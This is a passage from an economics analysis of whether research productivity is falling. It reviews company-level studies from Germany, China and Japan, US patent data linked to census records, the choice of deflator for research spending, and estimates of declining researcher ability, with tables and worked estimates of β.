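The company estimates so far cover only the United States, which has led the world in technology since the Second World War and grew exceptionally fast in the decades after it. Its falling research productivity could therefore be a return to normal. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, tested this by applying the company-level method to Germany and China, the largest research spenders in the European Union and Asia.

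### Company records from Germany and China

The German data come from an annual innovation survey that covered 64,902 companies between 1992 and 2017. The median company has 31 employees. The Chinese data cover 3,947 companies listed on the country's stock exchanges between 2001 and 2019, with a median of 1,775 employees.

Boeing and Hünermund follow the rules used for the American sample and compare each company's research productivity in one decade with the next. They deflate research spending by the wage of highly skilled employees in Germany and by the science-sector wage in China. They keep the four output measures, except that sales of new products replace stock-market value in Germany, where few companies are publicly traded.

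| Country | Output measure | Companies | Growth of effective research per year | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Sales | 1,121 | 3.8% | −7.8% |
| Germany | Employment | 1,317 | 2.8% | −7.0% |
| Germany | Sales per worker | 966 | 1.5% | −2.4% |
| Germany | Sales of new products | 230 | 4.9% | −3.7% |
| China | Sales | 516 | 21.4% | −27.3% |
| China | Employment | 332 | 24.0% | −15.4% |
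| China | Sales per worker | 480 | 21.0% | −23.1% |
| China | Market value | 601 | 21.2% | −29.3% |

Research productivity falls by an average of 5.2 percent a year across the four German measures, which halves it in 13 years. In China, it falls by an average of 23.8 percent a year, halving about every three years, while effective research grew by 21.9 percent a year.

In a later OECD essay, *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*, the two economists call the German figure remarkably similar to the one for the whole US economy, but this compares companies with an economy. Listed American companies are a closer match, and their research productivity fell by about 9 percent a year. The closest match is the US manufacturing census, which also includes unlisted companies and shows a decline of 7.8 percent a year, the same as the German figure for sales.

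Growth in research accounts for about 3.3 of the 5.2 points of decline in Germany, and slower company growth accounts for the rest. Sales of new products, the measure closest to innovation, grew a little faster in the later decades. Research productivity fell on that measure only because research grew even faster. In China, research growth accounts for most of the decline, and employment at these companies grew faster in the second decade than in the first.

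Boeing and Hünermund don't report how fast the companies grew, so β can't be calculated from their results, but the American β of 1.1 for sales allows a rough comparison. German companies would match it if their sales, after inflation, had grown by about 7 percent a year. At 4 percent a year, their β would be about 2. To match it, Chinese companies would need growth of 25 percent a year, enough to multiply their sales more than 50-fold between 2001 and 2019. Large companies are unlikely to have averaged such growth, so the Chinese β is probably higher than the American one. At 15 percent growth, it would be 1.8.

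### Why the Chinese fall may not measure the frontier

In 2001, Chinese companies could improve by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere as well as by inventing their own. As a company catches up, it has less left to adopt.

Suppose a researcher who adapts foreign technology adds 1 percent a year to a company's sales, and one who invents something new adds 0.2 percent. If four fifths of a company's researchers adapt and one fifth invent, each adds 0.84 percent on average. If the proportions reverse over ten years, the average falls to 0.36 percent, a decline of about 8.5 percent a year. That is more than a third of the measured Chinese decline, although neither adapting nor inventing has become harder.

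Boeing and Hünermund favor this explanation. They describe China as moving from growth driven by capital investment toward growth led by innovation and, in the OECD essay, from imitation to invention at the frontier. Their best evidence is that research productivity fell by only 7.3 percent a year between 2010–2014 and 2015–2019, which is within the American range. They therefore warn against projecting the 23.8 percent decline forward.

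The slowdown in the decline also has a simpler explanation. The share of listed companies doing any research rose from 40 percent in the first decade to 91 percent in the second, and many of those already doing some probably started with very little. A company that goes from five researchers to 40 must grow eight times as fast to keep its research productivity constant. If it was growing by 10 percent a year, it would have to grow by 80 percent. No company can do that for long, so measured research productivity falls steeply while companies build their research departments and more slowly afterward. Duplicated work also matters most when companies hire this quickly. With λ at 3/4 instead of one, the Chinese decline would be about 5 percentage points a year smaller.

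Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in the policy brief *More R&D, less growth?*, also attribute China's decline partly to state policy that directs research toward technological self-sufficiency and national security. *Decline in Research Productivity Harms Economic Growth*, a summary by ZEW, the German institute that published the brief, adds that productivity could keep falling quickly if security sets the priorities. Neither document measures how state direction affected particular companies. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because Boeing and Hünermund describe policy as increasingly mission-driven, yet the decline eased in the late 2010s. State direction may still have done harm that the end of the initial hiring boom concealed.

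Companies can also relabel ordinary spending as research to get state subsidies. Boeing and Hünermund don't test for this. If a quarter of the research reported in the second decade was relabeled spending, and none in the first, China's decline would be about 21 percent a year instead of 23.8. Relabeled spending would have to make up more than four fifths of reported research to bring China down to the German rate, so it can't be the main explanation.

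Part of the fall may have nothing to do with research. A ZEW brief on Chinese innovation reports that productivity growth in the whole economy and in manufacturing fell by half or more after the global financial crisis. It attributes some of this to policy distortions that kept resources from moving to better companies. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 removes the crisis from the data but not the slower growth that followed. The records cover only two decades, so each company contributes a single comparison between one decade and the next, and nobody can check whether the decline was steady.

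### Japanese industries

Catch-up is a less likely explanation in Japan, which was already rich and has spent around 3 percent of its GDP on research for more than 20 years. In *On the Decline of R&D Efficiency*, Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019) study whole industries because productivity at single companies is too erratic and often falls for long periods. They divide each industry's TFP growth by its research spending, adjusted by average hourly pay instead of a skilled wage, and compare 1996–2005 with 2006–2015.

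For Japanese manufacturing as a whole, research productivity fell by 4.2 percent a year if 2009 is included and rose by 3.5 percent a year if it is left out. The gap implies that the 2009 slump erased roughly four years of ordinary growth. One reason to exclude 2009 is that a collapse in demand is weak evidence about how productive research is. But excluding the slump while keeping the recovery that followed makes the second decade look better than it was, so the true rate is probably between the two figures.

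The same calculation for other countries, with 2009 included, gives declines of 6.7 percent a year in German manufacturing, 7.8 percent in British, 13.7 percent in French and 25.0 percent in American. The German figure is close to the company estimates. The American figure is not credible as a measure of ideas, and the decline becomes a rise of 2.1 percent a year when Miyagawa and Ishikawa count only research beyond what replaces obsolete knowledge. TFP growth over a single decade can be close to zero, and a ratio with such a small numerator is very unstable.

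In regressions on 54 Japanese manufacturing industries over the 20 years, the estimated effect of research on TFP growth was 37 percent smaller in the second decade than in the first, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 90 percent to a rise of about 17 percent. The regressions therefore don't confirm a decline, but they also give little reason to think that research productivity was constant.

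Miyagawa extended the data to 2018 in *Declining R&D efficiency*, and the newer figures show a clearer fall. The last column of the table is TFP growth divided by effective research, with the first period set to 100.

| Period | TFP growth in Japanese manufacturing per year | Effective research (2000 = 1) | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 1.96% | 0.98 | 100 |
| 2000–2010 | 1.80% | 1.08 | 83 |
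| 2010–2018 | 0.85% | 1.13 | 38 |

The 2009 slump can't explain the drop in the last period, because it came in the middle period and makes that period look worse. Between the midpoints of the first and last periods, research productivity fell by 5.9 percent a year while TFP grew by about 1.6 percent a year, which gives a β of 3.7. That is close to the 3.4 for the American economy, but the agreement depends partly on the choice of dates. The first two periods alone give a β of about 1.3, and the last two give about 6.4.

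Japan reached this β differently from China. Effective research in manufacturing rose by only 15 percent in 16 years, so nearly all of the decline comes from slower TFP growth. This is what a β above 3 predicts for a country that barely expands its research. At the American value, Japan would have needed research to grow by more than 5 percent a year to keep TFP growing at 1.6 percent, but research grew by less than 1 percent a year. Anything else that slowed Japanese productivity would produce the same numbers, however. Miyagawa acknowledges that TFP also depends on workers' skills and how companies are organized, and therefore tries patents as a second measure. Per unit of research, new applications as a share of existing patents were 44 percent lower in 2006–2015 than in 1996–2005. But this measure tends to fall even when the number of applications is steady, because the stock of existing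 patents grows.

### What the same method can show

The German and Chinese results rule out some explanations of the American decline. Errors in American company accounts or wage data would not make research productivity fall in a German survey. Companies' tendency to list on a stock exchange in boom years would not explain the German decline either, because most German companies never list.

But repeating a method repeats its biases, including those from dropping shrinking companies and from counting customers taken from rivals. In the OECD essay, Boeing and Hünermund acknowledge the second bias and cite earlier work showing that research raises productivity by more than it diverts business. They add that a company's growth includes gains from technology developed elsewhere. If such spillovers slowed, the company's own research would seem to become less productive.

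The German survey has its own selection problem, because participation is voluntary and only about 2 percent of the companies stayed long enough to enter the calculation. Those that answer for two decades may be established companies whose growth slows with age. German and American companies also use much of the same technology and sell in many of the same markets, so Germany is not a fully independent test.

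FORRT, a project that catalogs replications, lists Boeing and Hünermund's paper as the only replication of Bloom and colleagues. More recent work on other countries uses different methods. South Korea's central bank found that companies' productivity growth fell from 6.1 percent a year in 2001–2010 to 0.5 percent in 2011–2020, despite some of the highest research spending in the world (The Asia Business Daily, *Bank of Korea*). The bank partly blames a shift away from basic research, whose share of companies' research spending fell from 14 percent in 2010 to 11 percent in 2021 (The Korea Times, 2024). In *Does the Productivity J-curve Explain Korea's Economic Slowdown?*, Inui and Kim (2025) examine whether productivity looks lower than it is because assets built up through research and software spending are left out of the statistics. Neither study gives a figure comparable to the German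 or Chinese ones.

*R&D productivity* (Czarnitzki and Confraria 2025) covers more countries, using data on the world's 2,500 largest corporate research spenders from 2004 to 2022. It estimates how much a company's output rises when it spends more on research, which is closer to λ than to β. At American companies, doubling research was associated with 22 percent higher sales per employee before the financial crisis and 20 percent in 2020–2022. Over the same period, the figure fell from 17 to 15 percent in the European Union and from 18 to 14 percent in Japan. Ando and colleagues found the opposite trend among American factories, where the effect of research on productivity nearly doubled. The two results aren't directly comparable, since sales per employee at a global company also reflect its prices and its business abroad.

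The Chinese companies in this sample differ sharply from those in the earlier study. Their average research budget, adjusted for inflation, roughly doubled from €47 million in 2008–2010 to €97 million in 2016–2019, and the average number of inventions they patented in at least two major offices rose from 5 to 12 a year. Patents per euro of research therefore held steady or rose slightly, in years when the company-level method shows growth per researcher collapsing. The companies on the list changed over time, and Chinese companies may have become more willing to patent abroad, but the gap between the two results suggests that much of the 23.8 percent decline reflects how fast Chinese companies could grow rather than how many inventions their researchers produced.

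## Are inventors producing fewer patents per researcher?

At large Chinese companies, patents per euro of research held steady or rose in years when growth per researcher collapsed. A similar split may be hidden in American data. Bloom and colleagues usually infer ideas from growth, so anything that keeps a good idea from raising output looks like a shortage of ideas. Patents count ideas more directly, because the patent office grants one only for a new invention. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, patents and TFP are both common measures of research output.

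### The older decline, and what a patent is worth

From the 1970s on, patents per researcher and per research dollar fell in the United States and other countries. Robert Evenson documented the decline in 1984, and Zvi Griliches surveyed the research on patent statistics in 1990. Productivity kept growing despite this decline. If a roughly constant number of patents a year accompanies constant percentage growth, the average patent must raise productivity by a percentage rather than a fixed amount.

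Samuel Kortum built a theory on this observation in 1997. He treats research as a search for better techniques, in which each attempt is a random draw and an inventor patents only a technique that beats the best existing one. The next attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of setting a new record after 99 attempts, and a 1 in 1,000 chance after 999. In his model, the quality of the draws follows a Pareto distribution, a long-tailed distribution in which a new record beats the old one by the same average percentage however high the old one was.

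The yearly number of patents per product line then equals the growth rate of the total number of attempts. If that total grows by 4 percent a year, 100 product lines yield about four patents a year, both now and in 50 years, when there are seven times as many researchers. Growth stays constant while patents per researcher fall to a seventh of their current level. With λ at one, β in this model equals the exponent of the Pareto distribution, which is larger when excellent draws are rarer.

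Romer's model predicts the opposite. In it, each patent adds a new design of equal worth, and inventors build on all earlier designs, so patents per researcher should rise in proportion to the stock of designs. The fall in patents per researcher therefore looked like good evidence against a β of zero.

The count could also fall because patents were getting better. Lanjouw and Schankerman (2004), in *Patent Quality and Research Productivity*, studied American manufacturers from 1980 to 1993 and built an index of patent quality from several indicators. Companies with higher-quality patents produced fewer of them for the same amount of research, so part of a fall in the count can reflect a change in what companies chose to patent.

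### Counting every American company's patents

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, redid the count with much broader data. They linked US patents applied for between 1977 and 2016 to Census Bureau records of nearly all private nonfarm companies with employees, and matched 92 percent of the patent records that belong to American owners.

Research spending at these companies rose 2.9-fold over the period while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same pattern Bloom and colleagues found. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among listed companies alone, this ratio ended below its starting point, as in the older studies.

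Much of the difference comes from a change in who patents. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from 78 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s, as companies in software, wholesale, professional services and management gained share. Listed companies' share of domestic patents fell from 63 percent to 55 percent over the same period. A study of manufacturers or listed companies therefore misses a growing part of American invention.

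Fort and colleagues adjust research spending for consumer prices instead of dividing it by a skilled wage, which makes their result conservative. If skilled wages rose one percentage point a year faster than prices, patents per effective researcher rose about 2.1-fold instead of 1.5-fold.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of β for patents. The patent office issued its four-millionth patent at the end of 1976 and its nine-millionth in 2015, so the stock roughly doubled. If each patent adds equally to the stock, patents per researcher vary with A^(1−β). A 1.5-fold rise in patents per researcher then gives a β of about 0.4, and a 2.1-fold rise gives a β of about zero, as in Romer's model. Both are far below the estimates of 3 or more for the American economy. The calculation counts trivial and great patents equally, and changes in how readily companies patent also affect the result.

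### Does an extra research dollar still produce patents?

A ratio for the whole economy can rise because the mix of companies changed. Fort and colleagues therefore also follow each company over time, with an equation that resembles the knowledge-stock model:

patents = company constant × period constant × K^η

K is the company's stock of research, which loses 15 percent of its value a year. The exponent η is the percentage by which patents rise when K rises by one percent. The company constant removes lasting differences in how well companies invent, and the period constant removes changes that affect all companies, such as a new patent law.

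Because only some companies answer the government's research surveys, Fort and colleagues also measure K by payroll. The narrowest measure covers the payroll of a company's research laboratories, a broader one covers its sites for management and for professional and technical services, and the broadest covers all its workers. The table gives η for 1977–1981 and for the last period with data, which is 2012–2016 for patents and 2007–2011 for the other two columns.

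| Measure of research | Patents | Citations received | Breakthrough patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 0.27 → 0.51 | 0.31 → 0.43 | 0.16 → 0.38 |
| Professional and management payroll | 0.26 → 0.39 | 0.27 → 0.29 | 0.21 → 0.33 |
| Laboratory payroll | 0.09 → 0.20 | 0.15 → 0.10 | 0.14 → 0.10 |
| Total payroll | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.76 |

These values come from the paper's appendix, while the main text gives 0.48 instead of 0.51 for the end of the first series. Either way, a company that doubled its research stock got about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 40 percent more in the 2010s. Hausman, Hall and Griliches had earlier studied 128 companies and found that the response of patents to research fell between 1968 and 1974. The two declines in the table, both for laboratories, are within the margin of error. Fort and colleagues suspect that laboratories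 increasingly do research for other companies, which then own the patents.

η measures how much more a company gets by expanding, so it is similar to λ but at the company level. A higher η does not by itself mean that ideas are as easy to find as before, because any general decline would appear in the period constant. Fort and colleagues estimate 18 sets of these constants, using different measures of patents and research, and find a statistically significant long-run decline in only two. They conclude there is no systematic evidence of a decline common to all companies.

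That tally is weak evidence, because when η changes over time the period constant depends on the unit of K. In the regression of patents on research spending, the constant falls 28-fold by the last period. Measuring the same spending in units a thousand times as large would shrink this fall to about 5-fold. The constant and η have to be interpreted together. If the unit is a thousand dollars, a company with a research stock of $100 million would have gotten about 40 percent fewer patents from it in the 2010s than in the late 1970s, and only companies with more than about $1 billion would have gotten more. The margins of error are wide, but in this case the company-level estimates look less favorable than the rising ratio. Fort and colleagues write that this regression gives "some support" to the idea that patents are getting harder to find.

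### From patents to growth

Fort and colleagues then ask whether companies that add patents faster also grow faster, comparing each five-year period with the next. An increase of 10 percentage points in the growth of a company's patent stock went with 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker in 1977–1982 and 4.7 points more in 1982–1987. Since then the figure has moved between 2.3 and 4.4 points, and it was 3.7 in 2012–2017. They describe the link as both "fairly steady" and strengthening. "Fairly steady" fits better, because the link strengthens only if the weak first period is included.

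Predicting total sales instead, while holding employment growth constant, gives a much smaller effect of 0.6 points in the last period. This estimate probably understates the value of patents, since a company with a successful invention hires more people.

The sales estimates let them divide the growth of patenting companies into parts. The table adds up their five-year figures by decade, in percent.

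| Period | Total sales growth | Predicted by patents | Predicted by employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1987 | 7 | 5 | 10 | −7 |
| 1987–1997 | 38 | 3 | 11 | 25 |
| 1997–2007 | 25 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| 2007–2017 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

Patents predicted 3 to 7 points of growth in every decade. The part of growth not explained by patents or employment declined, which is why the paper is titled *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*.

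The decline starts from a high point in 1987–1992 that is partly artificial, because the Census Bureau's business census first covered finance in 1992. Unexplained growth was also negative in 1977–1982, a period that ended in a deep recession. In the version that predicts sales per worker, unexplained growth in 2012–2017 does not differ significantly from its level at the start. There is fair evidence of a slowdown since the 1990s, but not of a steady decline over 40 years.

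### How both findings can be true

Growth per unit of research is the product of two ratios:

growth ÷ research = (patents ÷ research) × (growth ÷ patents)

In the data of Fort and colleagues, research spending rose about 2.9-fold while growth stayed flat, so growth per research dollar fell by the same factor. Patents per research dollar rose 1.5-fold, so growth per patent must have fallen more than 4-fold. The accounting that Bloom and colleagues use cannot show which of these two ratios fell, because it treats output growth as the growth of ideas. Fort and colleagues object that such accounting can always fit the data by choosing a different β for each field and period.

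*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a forum post, considers what happens if output rises with A^σ instead of in proportion to A. Many combinations of λ, β and σ then fit the same data on research and growth. If σ is constant, it only rescales the estimate of β, so a true β of 1 and a σ of 0.5 give a measured β of 2. But if σ falls over the decades, the measured β is positive even when the true β is zero.

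Growth per patent fell 4-fold while the link from patents to growth stayed steady. These findings are compatible because they use different units. Fort and colleagues relate sales growth to percentage growth in the patent stock. A company with 100 patents that adds 10 therefore gets the same predicted boost as a company with 1,000 patents that adds 100, although the second needed ten times as many new patents.

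In the table of sales growth, patents predicted about as much growth in 2007–2017 as in 1977–1987, but companies were spending nearly three times as much on research by the end. The sales growth that patents predicted per research dollar therefore fell almost as much as Bloom and colleagues would expect. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more research predicts more patents but not faster growth of the patent stock. They argue that no single company's stock could keep growing at an ever higher rate, and they report that the growth rate of the whole country's patent stock did rise.

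Bloom and colleagues' definition gives a partial answer, because their claim concerns ideas and "the exponential growth they imply." By that definition, returns are diminishing if the number of patents rises while their effect on growth shrinks. Nicholas Bloom and Charles Jones commented on drafts of the 2026 paper, according to its acknowledgments.

Researchers still disagree about why each patent now adds less growth. Part of the benefit of an invention goes to other companies, which imitate it or build on it. Fort and colleagues point out that any weakening of these benefits shows up in the unexplained part of their estimates. They suggest that large companies may have become better at keeping rivals away from their ideas. But the unexplained part would also shrink if new inventions were narrower and so less useful to anyone but their owners, which would be a problem with the ideas themselves.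 Their data cannot separate these two causes.

Some of the growth may also have moved abroad, since Fort and colleagues, like the manufacturing census, count only sales by companies' American sites.

### Are patents a fair count of ideas?

In 1982, Congress created a specialized court for patent appeals, and courts later made software easier to patent. Companies also learned to file many overlapping patents to keep competitors out. If a third of patents in the 2010s covered work that companies wouldn't have patented in the 1970s, the 1.5-fold rise would disappear. For patents per research dollar to have fallen as far as growth did, such patents would have to make up 77 percent of the total.

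Fort and colleagues address this partly with period constants, which absorb any change in law or practice that affects all companies equally, but not one that affects large companies or software companies more. They also argue that if patents had become worse, the link between patents and growth would have weakened. This is a poor test for padding, because if every company began filing two patents where it once filed one, the number of patents would double but their percentage growth would soon return to its old rate, and the coefficient measuring that link would hardly change.

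Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues' best defense is to weight patents by quality. They count citations from other companies' patents within five years of the grant, and these citations per research dollar rose until they flattened in the last decade. But citing habits have also changed. In the earlier version of the study (2025), they cite work by Kuhn and co-authors, who found that a small number of patents now make most citations and that citing and cited patents have less in common than they once did.

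Kelly and co-authors' breakthrough measure compares the text of each patent with that of earlier and later ones, instead of using citations. A patent scores high if it differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, and the top 5 percent count as breakthroughs. Past examples include the telephone and frozen food. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged with personal computers and the internet, peaked in the 1990s, then fell steeply, though they ended above their starting level. A 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk reports that the ratio tripled. Comparing only the first and last periods leaves out the steep fall in between, which looks a lot like diminishing returns within one wave of technology. The recent recovery could be the start of another wave.

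Other evidence on quality is less encouraging. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of studies, includes Funk and Owen-Smith's 2017 analysis of 2.9 million US patents. Their index, which is high when later inventors cite a patent without also citing the work it built on, declined between 1977 and 2005. The changes that Kuhn and co-authors found may distort the index because it depends on citations.

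The 2025 version also used the stock market's valuation of patents, which economists infer from how a company's share price moves on the day a patent is granted. By this measure, the response to research fell over time. The 2026 version leaves the measure out of its results. Share prices reflect what an invention will earn its owner, including profits from blocking rivals, so they measure quality imperfectly. Still, this was the only one of the four measures that included expected commercial success, and the only one that declined.

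Patent counts also leave out ideas that companies keep secret or can't patent. Fort and colleagues concede that these ideas could matter more for growth than patented ones and could be getting harder to find. The total also depends on the mix of fields. Most of the increase in patents came from electrical engineering, which includes computing and telecommunications, where one product can involve thousands of patents, while a drug may involve only a few. Shifting research from drugs to phones would raise patents per dollar even if neither field had become more productive.

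Some critics take flat growth as evidence that patents are a poor measure of research output. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that American productivity growth didn't rise along with patenting, and cites Anne Marie Knott's finding that company revenue per research dollar fell 65 percent in 30 years. Fort and colleagues see the same gap as a sign that something else is holding growth back. It's unclear from the gap alone which view is right. Padding probably accounts for some of the rise in patents, and perhaps all of it, but it's hard to find a fall as steep as the one in growth per researcher in any count that covers all companies.

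### If the obstacle comes after invention

The Economic Innovation Group, which employs Nathan Goldschlag, one of the economists who did the study, applies this result to AI in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. It argues that millions of AI researchers might not produce a productivity boom if the main obstacle is getting ideas into use. It suggests three possible causes: slower spread of ideas between companies, an aging population, and regulation that protects established companies. The Asterisk article emphasizes competition, citing a finding by Decker and co-authors that the average company's productivity grew as fast as before while less productive companies gained market share.

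Suppose AI doubled a company's research stock, raising its yearly patents by about 40 percent, so that its patent stock grew by 28 percent over five years instead of 20. The company-level estimates imply that its sales per worker would then grow by about 3 percentage points more over the five years, or its total sales by about half a point more with employment held constant. These estimates are correlations, and they leave out what other companies would gain.

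How far β would mislead depends on the kind of obstacle. If regulators, factories and sales teams can bring only a certain number of inventions to market each year, extra research only adds to the backlog and helps less than β suggests. But an aging workforce might lower growth by the same amount however many ideas there are. In that case, the historical β reflects a slowdown that a shortage of ideas didn't cause, and extra research would help more than β suggests. The steady link between patents and growth is evidence against a strict limit on inventions so far, because companies that add patents faster still grow faster. But that link comes from decades in which research grew slowly enough for companies to keep up, and AI could add inventions much faster.

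## How should research effort be counted?

Companies and governments mostly record what they spend on research, not how much research they do, so nearly every estimate of β depends on how economists convert money into effort. Bloom and colleagues divide spending by a skilled wage, while Fort and colleagues adjust it for consumer prices.

### Why economists divide by a wage

If laboratories bought only researchers' time, dividing their spending by a wage would give the number of people hired. Laboratories also buy equipment and materials, but Bloom and colleagues use a "lab equipment" model, in which research uses up ordinary goods, to show that a wage is still the right deflator.

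The economy produces output Y from capital K and labor L, and θ is the weight of capital:

Y = K^θ × (A × L)^(1−θ)

A share s of output goes to research, and each unit of it adds the same amount to the technology level A:

yearly increase in A = α × s × Y

Rearranging the production equation gives Y = (K/Y)^(θ/(1−θ)) × A × L. Substituting this for Y and dividing both sides by A gives:

growth rate of A = α × s × (K/Y)^(θ/(1−θ)) × L

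The right-hand side no longer contains A. If the research share, the population and the ratio of capital to output stay constant, so does the growth rate. A fixed number of people can therefore sustain a constant growth rate, so β is zero.

Spending on research still rises, because it is a share of output, which grows with A. Suppose 1,000 workers each produce $100,000 of goods a year and earn $60,000, and the economy spends 3 percent of its output on research. That is $3 million, enough to hire 50 people. If A grows by 1.5 percent a year, then after 46 years everyone produces and earns twice as much, and research spending is $6 million at constant prices. Dividing this by the wage still gives 50 researchers, so research productivity has not changed. Dividing it by a price index gives twice as much research for the same growth, so research productivity seems to have halved. Because A has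 doubled, β appears to be one when it is really zero.

For a single field, a price index raises β by the growth of wages after inflation divided by the growth of the field's technology.

The model describes a whole economy, in which wages and technology rise together. Bloom and colleagues extend it to many products, provided that the number of products grows as fast as the population. In some versions wages also rise with product variety. Research productivity should then increase under constant returns, so a measured fall is even harder to reconcile with them. But the model fits chips badly, because chip density grew by 35 percent a year, far faster than any wage. For single fields, the case for deflating by a wage is simpler. Dividing research spending by a wage gives a number of people, and the question is whether a constant number of people can sustain constant growth.

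An effective researcher is a person plus the usual share of equipment and materials. Counting AI systems as researchers assumes they get such a share too.

### Comparing the deflators

The skilled wage in the Bloom study is the average personal income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The series begins in 1939, so Bloom and colleagues extend it back through the 1930s using GDP per person. The series measures yearly income rather than hourly pay, so longer hours would also raise it.

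GDP per person can also replace the wage, because in the model wages are a fixed share of output per worker. Bloom and colleagues recalculated all their results this way and describe the new results as similar. For new drugs, the estimated decline in research productivity shrank from 3.5 to 2.4 percent a year, so GDP per person must have risen about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the income series between 1970 and 2014. The chip and crop estimates cover nearly the same years. If the same gap applies to them, β falls from 0.19 to 0.16 for chips and from 4.5 to 3.7 for corn, on the broad count of research.

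Statistical agencies also publish price indexes for research, which track the cost of what laboratories buy. The 2017 working paper gives no estimate based on one, but the model implies which way the result would move. If research spending is split evenly between pay and goods, such an index rises only half as fast as wages, after inflation. In the example above, measured effort would then grow half as fast as A, and β would appear to be 0.5 instead of zero.

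Counting scientists avoids the need for a deflator. When Bloom and colleagues did this with the manufacturing census, the yearly decline fell from 7.8 to 6.0 percent, but the 6.0 may be wrong. Bui's slides on the 2020 version list it beside a 2.3-fold fall over ten years, which would be 8.3 percent a year. The neighboring row, which weights every company equally, has the opposite mismatch, with a 1.9-fold fall and a rate of 8.1 percent. Two entries have probably been swapped. If the rates were swapped, counting scientists hardly changes the decline. If the fold falls were swapped, it slows the decline by 1.8 points.

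### What one percentage point does

An error that stays the same size from year to year does no harm. If the deflator is always a fifth too low, research productivity is wrong by the same factor in every year, and its rate of decline is still right. The error matters when it grows:

change in β = error in the yearly growth of effort ÷ growth rate of A

The table applies this to estimates from the 2017 working paper. Corn and wheat use the broad count of research.

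| Field | Growth of A per year | β | Change in β per point of error | β if effort grew one point slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 35% | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Sales of listed companies | 10% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| American economy | 1.5% | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Corn | 1.4% | 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Wheat | 0.9% | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

The effect of an error in the deflator depends on how the estimate is used. A one-point error changes β by about 15 percent for both chips and corn. For chips, the change in β looks small, from 0.19 to 0.17, but it nearly doubles the long-run gain from a permanent doubling of research, from about 35-fold to about 65-fold (calculated with unrounded β). For corn, the gain from doubling research rises only from 17 to 20 percent. The growth in research needed to keep progress steady changes by one point in every field.

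Errors in the growth rate of research effort compound, so they have a large effect on the totals. If effective research on chips grew one percentage point a year more slowly than Bloom and colleagues estimate, the rise since 1971 would be 12-fold rather than 18-fold. For corn, growth in measured research explains only part of the decline in research productivity, because yield growth also slowed. Even if research on corn had not grown at all, research productivity would still have fallen by about 2 percent a year, which gives a β of about 1.4.

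### Did researchers become less able?

When a research workforce expands quickly, the new researchers may be less able. If they are, a headcount overstates the growth in effort, and the estimate of β is too high.

Weaker recruits earn less, so dividing research spending by a wage can correct for differences in talent, but only if the wage is for a fixed level of ability. Suppose a laboratory employs ten researchers at $100,000 each, then adds ten who are half as able and earn $50,000 each. Spending rises from $1 million to $1.5 million. Dividing it by $100,000, the wage of a researcher of the original ability, gives 15, the true amount of effort. Dividing it by the average wage, now $75,000, gives 20, the number of people, because the drop in ability reduces spending per person and the average wage equally.

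*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) shows algebraically that the right deflator is the pay for a fixed amount of ability, which nobody can calculate from average pay without knowing average ability.

Bloom and colleagues use the income of all male graduates, not only researchers. Their method would therefore correct for a fall in researchers' ability relative to other graduates, but not for a fall in the ability of graduates in general. Ekerdt and Wu find that the growth of college attendance caused most of the fall in researchers' ability.

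To measure ability, Ekerdt and Wu start with a survey that asks American graduates what they mainly do at work. They count scientists, engineers and people in related jobs whose main activity is research or development, and use census data to extend the count back to 1960. By this count, the number of researchers rose about sixfold from 1960 to 2017, and their share of the labor force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

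They then build a model in which people choose whether to go to college and whether to work in research, depending on their abilities and the pay on offer. They can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from two patterns in pay:

- **The spread of earnings.** When an occupation takes in people of lower ability, the gap between its best and worst paid should widen. It did widen after 1960, both among researchers and among other graduates.
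- **People who change jobs.** Someone who moves into or out of research is probably close to the dividing line between the two. Between 2013 and 2015, researchers who moved earned about 6 percent less than those who stayed, which suggests that the marginal researcher is less able than the average one.

The model that best fits these patterns implies that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. A sixfold increase in the number of researchers therefore amounted to only about a threefold increase in effort.

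Correcting for researchers' ability makes a large difference to β. Using headcounts, Ekerdt and Wu get a φ of −0.8, or a β of 1.8. The correction raises the model's predicted long-run growth rate by a factor of 1.85. Since that rate is inversely proportional to β, the corrected β is about 1.0. The rest of the gap between this and Bloom and colleagues' 3.4 has other causes, including that Ekerdt and Wu's period starts in the 1960s instead of the 1930s.

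A 49 percent fall over 57 years is about 1.2 percent a year, so it works like the deflator error in the table above. Subtracting this rate from the decline that Bloom and colleagues measure for the American economy lowers their β from 3.4 to about 2.6, although nobody has estimated the change in ability before 1960. The same rate would cut the 18-fold rise in chip research to about 11-fold. Guzey and colleagues supposed that the chip industry's loss of talent cut ideas per person fourfold, but the national rate implies a cut of about 1.7-fold over the same 43 years.

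### How reliable is the talent estimate?

The estimate depends mostly on the widening spread of pay, which could have happened even if the mix of people in each job had not changed. Ekerdt and Wu find that the spread also widened among workers without degrees, though by less. They also consider whether it widened because older researchers were being paid for past discoveries, but it widened by a similar amount among researchers under 35.

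In an appendix to a later version of the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) extend the data to 2021 and estimate the fall in ability at 52.6 percent. Their sensitivity figures imply that if a tenth of the widening among researchers and other graduates had some other cause, the fall would be roughly 45 percent.

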